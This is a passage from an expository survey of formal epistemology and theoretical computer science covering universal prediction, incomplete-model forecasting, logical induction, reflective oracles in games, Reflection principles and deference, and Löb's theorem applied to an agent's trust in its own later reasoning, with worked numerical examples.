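The universal mixture would learn this sequence, because it contains a program that combines the two patterns. But if the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable, no program in the mixture generates the sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane prove in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that the normalised mixture still learns the predictable part. If a computable rule predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence, abstains on the others, and is never wrong about that sequence, the normalised mixture's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions the rule predicts.

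The proof relies on detecting programs that break the rule. An algorithm can check a program's output against the rule and halt the program at its first violation. Every program that breaks the rule then becomes one that prints a finite string and stops. Along any infinite sequence, such programs end up with a negligible share of the weight.

Without normalising, the result fails even for the simple copying pattern, because some programs stop printing. Suppose an algorithm builds a string one bit at a time. Whenever adding some bit is found to give a string with a value M above 2^-100, the algorithm adds the opposite bit. Each step uses up at least 2^-100 of the available value, so the algorithm must eventually stop adding bits. The two possible one-bit extensions then have a combined value of at most 2^-99. The string so far has a far higher value, since a short program containing the number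 100 can generate it and then print nothing more. The mixture therefore gives almost all its probability to the sequence having ended. If the odd-numbered bits come from a suitable chain of such strings, the probability of the correct even-numbered bit under the mixture falls below some fixed value less than 1 infinitely often.

The theorem here depends on normalising, which earlier seemed a drawback because it removes the lower bounds on M(x). Lattimore and colleagues note that normalising makes prediction no harder, since predictions are only limit computable with or without it. They left open how fast the normalised mixture learns such a pattern, and whether it also learns rules that give only the probability of a bit.

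### Forecasting with incomplete models

An agent can use hypotheses that leave some questions open instead of a mixture of complete hypotheses. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over sequences, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. One example is the set of all distributions in which each even-numbered bit repeats the one before, with any probabilities for the odd-numbered bits. Another describes a noisy sensor with three possible readings, each of which always has a probability of at least 0.1.

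Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, finite or infinite, there is a forecaster that learns all the true ones. If the process that generates the data belongs to a model on the list, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1. This holds even if an opponent chooses the process from within the model and reacts to the forecasts. Since several models can be true at once, the agent that was stuck between copying and pi could have listed "even-numbered bits repeat" and "odd-numbered bits follow pi" as separate models, and this forecaster would learn both.

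The method generalises the market used in logical induction, replacing traders with gamblers and setting prices that limit each gambler's winnings. If a forecast lies outside a convex set, some bet at the forecaster's prices has a positive expected return under every distribution in the set. For example, if the forecaster gives only 80% to "the next even-numbered bit will repeat the one before", a gambler can pay 80 cents for a bet that is certain to return a dollar under the copying model. If the forecasts stayed outside a true model by some margin, such a gambler would win without limit, which the prices prevent.

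This convergence is weaker than the merging of opinions that Bayesians with compatible priors can expect. Once they have learned a process, their forecasts of it are reliable arbitrarily far ahead, but here one has to choose in advance roughly how far ahead the forecasts should be reliable. The proof also shows only that suitable prices exist, not how hard they are to find.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a sharper result for a version of the universal mixture that can consult a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device mentioned earlier. If a computable model permits a range of probabilities for each bit, the expected total squared distance between the forecasts and the permitted range is at most (K + C) ln 2 / 2, where K is the length of the model's description in bits and C is a constant. Apart from C, this is the bound that the ordinary mixture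 satisfies for complete hypotheses. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the incomplete model where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis can gain on the predictor only where the model applies, and domination bounds its total gain. The proof does not work for the ordinary mixture, because that mixture's forecasts are uncomputable and so cannot be part of a computable hypothesis. The result also answers the question about rules that give only probabilities, for this predictor but not for the ordinary mixture.

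### Calibration about mathematical claims

A weather forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, but a logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to millions of further claims before a proof settles the first. Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems about its average bias, and the difference between them depends on this delay.

Take a list of claims φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... that an efficient algorithm can write down, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. A selection rule gives each day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1. It has to be efficient, and it may depend on the prices only continuously, just as traders' orders may. It could, for instance, select the days on which the price is between 60 and 70 cents, with weights that fade out near the edges. Let T_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. The average bias up to day n is

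B_n = (the sum of w_i × (P_i(φ_i) − T_i) for i up to n) / (the sum of w_i for i up to n).

The first theorem, recurring unbiasedness, states that if the weights sum to infinity, B_n comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. The bias cannot stay above 0.05 forever, but it may swing between 0.1 and −0.1 over longer and longer periods. A trader may be unable to profit from these swings because its money is tied up in shares that have not yet paid out. With $70 to risk, it can buy 100 underpriced shares at 70 cents each, but it must then wait for the proofs. If the proofs take a million days to arrive, the agent may be overpricing the claims by then.

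Under the second theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, B_n converges to zero if the selected days are far enough apart that an algorithm can settle each selected claim in time polynomial in the number of the next selected day. A trader can then collect its winnings from one claim before betting on the next, so it could keep profiting from any lasting bias. Kusum's predictor gets this kind of feedback after every bit, and its average bias converges to zero on every sequence, again for selections that depend continuously on the forecast.

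The feedback condition can be very restrictive for hard mathematical claims. Suppose that settling φ_n takes 2^n steps. A rule that selects days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 leaves enough time to settle each claim before the next. The sixth day in the series is 2^65,536, so the rule selects only five claims in the first billion days.

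## Forecasting a world that contains the forecaster

A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts. If enough drivers avoid a road because of a predicted jam, the road may stay clear. The universal mixture's guarantees do not cover such cases because they assume that some program could generate the data. If the data depend on the mixture's own forecasts, which no program can compute, there may be no such program. For the same reason, two agents who use the mixture to predict each other may each face a world that none of their hypotheses describes.

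### Two players who predict each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's code. If the first is going to play heads and the second can predict this, the second will play tails. But if the first can predict that, it will play tails too. So they cannot both predict correctly and act on their predictions. If each tries to run the other's program, it ends up running a copy of itself running a copy of the other, and neither finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, does not help, because it gives no answers about programs that use the oracle.

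Players who cannot read each other's code can still learn from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this in 1993 for games that the same players repeat forever. They assumed that each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. If the players also maximise their expected rewards, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a little by being the only one to change strategy.

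The grain of truth condition is hard to meet. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same form, so both priors contain a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer one of the strategies they consider.

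*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding the missing strategy may not solve the problem, because it changes the other player's beliefs and so its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. A solution needs a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

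Reflective oracles provide such a class. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. Each question specifies a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability above p. If T always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are as follows:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
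- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, and may choose its answer at random.

The third rule prevents a contradiction. Let R be a program that queries the oracle on whether R outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, R would never output 1, and if it always answered no, R would always output 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, R outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the third rule lets the oracle answer at random. No other probability of a yes is consistent. If the threshold in R's query were 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, so that R outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

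A program can't make the oracle inconsistent by repeating the question. If it queries the oracle about itself 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, 50/50 answers are still consistent, as they are for R.

Suppose a program T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, require a single cutoff between 0.3 and 0.5, below which the oracle always answers yes and above which it always answers no. If the cutoff is 0.4, the oracle in effect treats T as a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The oracle has divided the missing probability, which made the universal mixture only a semimeasure,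 between the two outputs, and the rules do not specify how it must do so.

### Why such an oracle exists

It is not obvious that one oracle can answer every question consistently, since programs can ask about programs that ask about them. Fallenstein and colleagues' proof uses an infinite table. For each question, the table gives the probability that the oracle answers yes. For each program, at each stage of its run, it gives the probability that the program will output 1. The proof revises the table by these rules:

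1. If a program has stopped, its entry becomes 1 or 0, depending on its output.
2. If a program is about to take an ordinary step, its entry becomes that of the next stage. If it is about to toss a coin or consult the oracle, its entry becomes the average over the possible next stages, weighted by their probabilities.
3. The entry for a question becomes 1 if the program's entry is above p and 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.

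A table that is one of its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle. For R, the only such table has 1/2 in both places. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists for all programs together, much as Brouwer's theorem guaranteed stable prices for the logical inductor. The theorem requires that the average of any two permitted revisions is also permitted, so the third rule must let the oracle randomise. If the oracle could answer only yes or no, 0 and 1 would be permitted but 1/2 would not.

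This proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm that approaches one in the limit. It lists all the questions, and at stage k it assigns each of the first k a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2^-k. It then runs the relevant programs for k steps to look for violations of the rules. If it finds none, it extends the assignment to the next question with finer probabilities. If every extension fails, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many options, and at least one path continues forever because a reflective oracle exists, so every answer eventually settles. As with the earlier method of accepting sentences provisionally, nothing indicates when an answer has settled.

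No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle outright. If one could, a program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and reliably do the opposite, as in Turing's proof about the halting problem. R avoids this contradiction only because it has to consult the oracle and gets a random answer.

### A mixture that belongs to its own class

An agent with a reflective oracle can find a program's probability of outputting 1 by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to a range of about a thousandth. The agent doesn't run the program, so this works even if the program would never finish. Leike and colleagues use this to build a mixture over all programs that can consult the oracle, and show that the mixture is itself such a program. It dominates every hypothesis in its class, including hypotheses about worlds that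 contain agents who use the same mixture.

Kusum notes that an oracle with fixed answers cannot achieve this. If programs may consult a halting oracle, the best mixture over them makes predictions that none of those programs can compute, and stronger oracles of this kind have the same problem.

The reflective mixture also escapes Putnam's diagonal argument, and a mixture of two hypotheses shows how. Let R now generate a sequence. Before each bit, R queries the oracle on whether the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The mixture starts with a weight of 0.2 on R and 0.8 on a coin that gives a 1 10% of the time. Suppose the first two bits are 1s.

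| Bits so far | Weight on R | Probability that R prints a 1 | Mixture's probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.943 | 0.524 | 0.5 |

For the first bit, the mixture's probability of a 1 is below 1/2 whatever R does, so R prints a 1 with certainty. For the second, R has enough weight to move the mixture's probability across 1/2. If that probability were above 1/2, R would print a 0, lowering it to 0.03. If it were below 1/2, R would print a 1, raising it to 0.74. The only consistent value is 1/2, so the oracle has to randomise so that R prints a 1 with probability 0.66. As the weight on R approaches 1, R's probability of printing a 1 approaches 1/2, and the mixture's prediction becomes correct.

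The same happens with the full mixture. Whenever its forecast differs from 1/2, R produces the outcome to which the mixture gave the lower probability, so the error is more than 1/2. Domination limits the total squared error, so with probability 1 the forecast differs from 1/2 only finitely often.

#### Hypotheses that refer to the forecasts

Kusum proves that the class also contains every hypothesis computable from approximations to the mixture's forecasts. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 0.9 − 0.6f, where f is the mixture's published forecast of a jam. A forecast of 0.9 would make the chance 0.36, and a forecast of 0.2 would make it 0.78. This hypothesis is in the class, so if it is true, the gap between the forecast and the actual chance must tend to zero, and the forecasts converge to 0.5625, the only forecast that equals the chance it produces. The ordinary mixture has no such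 guarantee, because a rule that refers to that mixture's uncomputable forecasts need not be a computable process.

The phrase "from approximations" is a restriction. In Oakes's example, the chance of rain jumps when the forecast passes 1/2, so an approximate forecast is not always enough to compute it. A program can query the oracle to find which side of 1/2 the forecast is on, but as with R, the answer may be random when the forecast is exactly 1/2.

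If a program of K bits computes a hypothesis from the forecasts, Kusum shows that the hypothesis's total logarithmic score can beat the mixture's by at most K + C bits on any sequence, where C is a constant. The bound for incomplete models described earlier follows from this. Kusum also extends that bound to longer horizons. Suppose a computable model gives a range for the probability of some event in the next m bits, such as at least one dry day in the coming week. The expected total squared distance between the mixture's forecasts and the permitted range is then at most

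m × (K + log₂ m + C) × ln 2 / 2,

with log₂ m rounded up. Here K is the number of bits needed to describe the model, including the horizon and the events. The horizon has to be fixed in advance.

A further theorem goes in the reverse direction, from the forecasts back to the hypotheses. Domination alone is not enough for this, because two priors can stay within a factor of two of each other on every string even if no program can compute one from the other. Kusum therefore modifies the mixture so that some of its forecasts encode the hypotheses' probabilities. Each string made up of a run of 1s followed by a 0 corresponds to one probability p that some hypothesis gives after some history, and the modified forecast after that string is 1/3 + p/3. A stored probability of 0.6 becomes a forecast of 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers it. Any infinite sequence begins with at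 most one such string, so the modified mixture's probability for a string is never less than a third of the original's.

The class then contains exactly the hypotheses computable from this one forecaster. Kusum leaves open whether the unmodified mixture has the same property. The theorem removes the oracle from the description of the class, but the forecaster that replaces the oracle is still uncomputable.

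### Players who learn

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions by asking a single question. Fallenstein and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and define a program that outputs 1 with probability

(expected reward of heads − expected reward of tails + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is yes. In matching pennies, the first player plays heads if the second is more likely to play heads, and the second plays heads if the first is more likely to play tails. These rules are consistent only if both play heads with probability 1/2. In any game of this kind, players who choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. The oracle also settles ties between actions, which were the obstacle to computing AIXI's choices in the limit.

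Those players can in effect access each other's strategies through the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues consider players who start with a mixture over all strategies that programs with the oracle can follow. They prove that such programs can also follow the best responses to these beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that the players' behaviour in a known, infinitely repeated game comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time.

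This result seems to conflict with a 2001 argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected reward. If small random amounts shift the payoffs, exact equality has probability zero, so the players do not randomise. But if they don't randomise, either they fail to predict each other or they pass up an easy win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem does not allow payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two expected rewards exactly equal, as it did with R and the mixture. The reply is sound, but it relies on the oracle to balance the players' beliefs, so the players do not have to learn to be unpredictable.

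Even if the players' priors contain a grain of truth, accurate predictions may not lead to good choices when the players do not know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always playing heads. The second could do better by playing tails. But each player's prior gives a high probability to receiving nothing ever again if it departs from its routine. Both correctly predict everything that happens, so neither has reason to experiment and discover its mistake.

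Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. An agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing a near-best response tends to 1.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues go further and have the agent predict itself. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a program that generates both its observations and its actions. The agent's choices can then be evidence about other agents. For example, it may believe that another agent runs similar code and will probably make the same choices.

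This matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability c, it expects 3c from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) from defecting, so cooperating is better if c is above 5/7. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which an action is evaluated by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken it. In causal decision theory, only the effects of the action count, so the agent should defect, because its choice has no effect on its copy. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential theory partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Neither these reasons nor the grain of truth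 condition settles which theory is right.

They also argue that a preference for short programs favours universes with similar agents. Describing a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes one copy of the code and a short instruction to use it twice, whereas describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000 bits. This gives the twin hypothesis enough weight for a modest run of matching choices to make it credible, although a twin is still unlikely at the outset because the second agent could be running any of a vast number of other programs.

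Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to include such agents in the agents' own class of hypotheses, and they propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative. The inductor answers questions only about the mixture's own predictions, such as whether the next bit is a 1 with probability above p, and the programs in the mixture may consult it. The researchers prove that a consistent inductor exists. Programs that never finish contribute nothing to its predictions, whereas a reflective oracle can assign their weight arbitrarily. However, all agents that use the inductor must share the same prior. Each can also consult it only a bounded number of times per action, so it can plan a fixed number of steps ahead but not over an infinite future.

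A self-predicting agent also needs some uncertainty about what it will do. If it were certain that it would defect, its credence about what follows cooperation would be undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the mixture to give every possible history a positive probability. They prove that such agents approach a state in which each acts almost optimally by its own beliefs, and those beliefs are almost correct about what happens. As in the matching pennies example, beliefs about actions that an agent never takes can remain wrong. An agent that always defects, for example, may never learn that its copy would have cooperated.

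### Which oracle, and whose

The universal mixture's main guarantee now extends to worlds that contain its users. Ideal reasoners can have accurate ideal credences about one another without contradiction, which the matching pennies argument had seemed to rule out. But these reasoners all consult the same oracle, and the theory does not explain how they come to share it.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must swerve left or right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right. One reflective oracle has both drivers swerve left and another has both swerve right. If each driver consults a different oracle, both may be certain of passing safely and then crash. The drivers' reasoning does not determine which oracle they consult. Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify, and speculate that the assumption might suit members of a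 common culture. They find it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself and its surroundings. Convergence still holds if the world does not use the oracle, as long as the class contains the process that generates the data.

The choice of reflective oracle can matter more than the choice of universal machine does for the ordinary mixture. Mixtures based on two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, but no similar bound holds for reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues show that every probability distribution over sequences, however uncomputable, becomes computable with some reflective oracle, because an oracle can encode the distribution in its answers about a program that never finishes. A mixture based on that oracle learns sequences that a mixture based on another may never learn. Requiring the oracle to be limit computable excludes the extreme cases but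 still leaves more than one possible oracle.

A physical agent would have to run something like Leike and colleagues' search and act on the answers it had found when it stopped. If an algorithm determines when the agent stops, Putnam's argument applies to the agent again. Two agents running the same search may also stop at different stages and act on different answers. Wyeth and colleagues observe that real people's reasoning about one another has to end somewhere because their computing power is limited, and offer reflective oracles as one possible model of how it ends. The model assumes that everyone's reasoning ends in the same place, and two limited agents would most need to establish this before relying on it.

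## Trust in one's own later beliefs

A single agent that goes on observing or thinking may also reach different answers on different days, so it has to decide how far to rely on what it will believe later. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a simple rule for this, called Reflection:

Cr_now(A | Cr_later(A) = r) = r.

In words, supposing that it will later have credence r in A, the agent should have credence r in A now.

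### When Reflection holds

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in rain tomorrow and will look at a barometer tonight.

| Barometer | Credence in this reading | Credence in rain, given this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the agent is certain that it will read the barometer correctly and conditionalize on the result, it knows that its later credence will be 0.7 exactly when the barometer is falling. Its current credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.7, so its current credence in rain given a later credence of 0.7 is also 0.7. The same reasoning works for 0.1. The current credence of 0.4 is the average of the two possible later ones.

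Reflection can fail if the agent lacks either certainty. David Christensen imagines someone about to take a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require this person to be 99% confident now that they will be able to fly after taking the drug. William Talbott imagines someone eating spaghetti who expects to forget the meal and to remember only that they have spaghetti at 10% of their meals. Reflection would require this person to have a credence of 0.1 that they are eating spaghetti, even as they eat it.

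Van Fraassen had defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument. Before taking the drug, the person would sell a $100 bet on being able to fly for a dollar. Afterwards they would buy it back for $99, so they are certain to lose $98. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, replies that this loss reveals only self-doubt. The person's present credences are coherent, and they merely expect to reason badly later. Briggs proves that Reflection holds for an agent that is certain it will conditionalize on true evidence, given some idealising assumptions such as perfect knowledge of its present credences. For other agents, the probability axioms give a corrected version:

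Cr_now(A | Cr_later(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that its later evidence will support. Suppose a friend, Persi, will report how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and otherwise he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will end up certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so your evidence will support a credence of only 0.95. D is therefore 0.05, and supposing that you will be certain of heads, your credence in heads now should be 0.95.

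In a harder example from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small university has what looks like strong evidence for a discovery, but knows that most scientists in this position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs accepts that Reflection applies here, so the scientist should doubt the discovery before the contrary evidence arrives, provided the scientist expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. This seems right, since the record of similar discoveries is already evidence.

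Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics by comparing most of their examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgement. Spohn (2023) writes that it is now well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions.

### Letting a later self decide

Reflection also fails when a later self reasons well but is unsure of its own credences. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such an expert modest. Suppose an agent is now 50% confident in each of two hypotheses, A and B, and might turn into either of these later selves:

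| Later self | Its credence in A if A is true | Its credence in A if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Misguided | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the reliable later self's credence in A will be 0.9, A must be true, so on that supposition the agent's credence in A should be 1, not 0.9. The later self does not draw this conclusion because it is not certain what its own credence is. The agent violates Reflection but has every reason to trust this later self, because it would win any bet at even odds, whichever hypothesis is true.

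A popular repair, New Reflection, requires the agent to adopt the credences that the expert would have if it learned what its own credences were. This permits deference to the misguided self as well as the reliable one. If the misguided self learned that its credence in A was 0.2, it would infer that A was true, and the agent infers the same from that supposition. The agent therefore satisfies New Reflection, even though the misguided self would lose every bet at even odds.

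Dorst and colleagues propose instead that an agent defers to an expert if, for every decision, it would rather have the expert's credences determine the choice than its own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E_now(X | E_later(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t, where E stands for an expected value. Supposing that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the agent's own estimate should be at least t. The agent must then also expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than its own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

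The condition has to cover all quantities, not only the probabilities of propositions. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, there are three possible worlds, and the agent trusts the expert's probability for every proposition in this sense. But the agent expects to lose 26 cents on a gamble that the expert would accept in every world. The gamble wins $29 in the first world and loses $3 in the second and $13 in the third.

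Total Trust also replaces the Dutch book argument for Reflection with a better one. If and only if an agent fails to value its later credences in this way, someone can offer it one decision now and another later, each with the option of not betting, that together make it certain to lose money overall. An agent can also defer on only some questions. Someone may trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas, and a person about to take LSQ may trust their later self about dinner but not about flying.

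### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

The agent with the barometer knew in advance how it would respond to each reading. An agent that plans to think for longer usually has no list of possible results and its responses to them. It could list the possible results of a simple test, such as whether 999,985,999,949 has a prime factor below 10,000. But it generally cannot find out where a long chain of reasoning will lead without going through it, so it has to trust the method if it is to rely on the conclusion in advance.

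An agent that reasons by proof would naturally express this trust as "whatever I prove is true". A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far a system can prove this about itself. If a system that can describe its own proofs proves "if I prove φ, then φ is true", it also proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can therefore trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

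To see why, let T be such a system, and suppose it proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

1. If T proves L, it can check that proof and so prove "T proves L". Together with L, this gives a proof of φ. T can carry out this argument too, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
2. Combining this with its trust about φ, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
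3. That is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
4. T can now check its proof of L and prove "T proves L". Together with L, this gives φ.

The axioms of arithmetic prove that 999,985,999,949 is composite, so they also prove "if these axioms prove that the number is composite, then it is". If they proved "if these axioms prove that the number is prime, then it is", they would also prove that the number is prime, and would be inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. It is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

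The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs in this way, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

The online post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* gives an example of this problem. An agent that expects to choose between two boxes has a theorem-proving program, which it could replace with a random guesser to save energy. To justify keeping the program, the agent wants to establish that if the program proves that box A is better, then box A is better. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove this only if it can prove that box A is better, whatever is in the boxes.

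A commenter objected that the agent need not prove that its program is useful, because it could predict the results of keeping the program and of guessing, and choose whichever is better. The post's author replied that predicting a good result from keeping the program amounts to proving that the program is useful. The commenter's suggestion works if the agent can already deduce what is in the boxes, because it then knows the program will choose well. The difficulty returns when the agent has to choose a method for decisions it has not yet worked through, which is when a limited agent most needs to rely on later reasoning.

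### Self-trust with probabilities

The same post asks whether an agent could be 99% confident of its own correctness without contradiction. A logical inductor, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit without limit, shows that an agent can have a good deal of trust in itself. Part of this is the trust in its axioms mentioned earlier. For any computable function f, however fast it grows,

P_n("no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols") → 1 as n → ∞.

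If the axioms are consistent, each of these sentences is a theorem, because one could in principle check every string of that length. The earlier result about lists of theorems therefore applies. The inductor can learn to trust a stronger theory in the same way, including one that proves the inductor's own axioms consistent.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm could achieve this by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone refutes it. A logical inductor does better, because if an efficient algorithm lists inconsistent theories, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth one is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradiction is extremely long. But it never becomes certain that no proof, however long, derives a contradiction from its own axioms.

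#### Knowing its own credences

A logical inductor also learns what its own current credences are. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be sentences that an efficient algorithm can list, let a_n and b_n be the ends of a range, and let δ_n be a margin that shrinks to zero. The introspection theorem has two parts:

- If P_n(φ_n) is inside the range by more than δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") is close to 1.
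- If P_n(φ_n) is outside the range by more than δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") is close to 0.

"Close" means that the error tends to zero as n grows. Nothing is guaranteed within the margin, and the inductor needs this leeway to handle paradoxes such as the sentence χ_n, "On day n, I will assign this sentence a probability below 80%."

| Price of χ_n on day n | Is χ_n true? | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
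|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | Yes | Buy | 40 cents |
| 79 cents | Yes | Buy | 21 cents |
| 80 cents | No | Sell | 80 cents |
| 90 cents | No | Sell | 90 cents |

If the price stayed clearly below 80 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying and make unlimited profits, and if it stayed clearly above, a trader could keep selling. The price must therefore converge to 80 cents:

P_n(χ_n) → 0.8 as n → ∞.

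Selling would be profitable at exactly 80 cents or at 80.0001 cents, and buying would be profitable at 79.9999 cents. But traders' orders have to vary continuously with the price, so on any given day they cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling between prices this close together. The price is sometimes just below 80 cents and sometimes at or just above it, in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit. If the sentences looked true more than 80% of the time, traders would buy, and if they looked true less often, traders would sell. By the earlier theorem on recurring unbiasedness, the share of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

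The reflective oracle avoided a similar paradox by answering at random. The inductor's prices are deterministic, but they are unpredictable enough at this precision to have the same effect. After day n, anyone with enough time can compute the price and find out whether χ_n was true.

#### Expecting no change on average

The next results concern an agent's later credences about the same sentences. Let f(n) be a day later than day n, chosen by a rule that is quick enough to compute by the time that day arrives. The theorem of no expected net update is

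P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)"),

where ≈ means that the difference tends to zero. The inductor's credence today is close to the average of the credences it expects to have later.

A trader enforces this too. Suppose the inductor keeps pricing φ_n at 40 cents while expecting a price of 60 cents on day f(n). The trader buys a share of φ_n for 40 cents and sells a contract for 60 cents that pays whatever the price of φ_n is on day f(n). On that day, the inductor's estimate of its own price is almost exact, so the trader can sell the share, buy back the contract for about the same amount, and keep the 20 cents.

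An agent can expect no change in its credence on average and still not trust its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes an agent that gives φ a credence of 0.5 and expects its later self to find out whether φ is true but "react insanely", moving to 0 if φ is true and to 1 if it is false. The agent's expected later credence is still 0.5. The misguided self in the earlier table passes the same test, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, but the reliable self fails it because its average credence in A is 0.55.

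#### The self-trust theorem

What the agent needs is something like

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If an agent supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of a sentence φ, then under that supposition it should be at least 95% confident of φ now. This cannot hold for every sentence. If φ is "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5", then supposing that the later credence will be above 0.5 makes φ false, so the agent's credence in φ should be about 0. The agent can judge φ better than its later self only because, under the supposition, it knows exactly which side of 0.5 the later credence is on.

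The self-trust theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p" with a gradual one. Let I_n be 0 if P_f(n)(φ_n) is at most p_n, and let it rise steadily to 1 as that credence increases by a small width δ_n. If p_n is 0.95 and δ_n is 0.02, for example, a later credence of 0.96 counts as one half. Count φ_n as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

E_n(φ_n × I_n) ≳ p_n × E_n(I_n),

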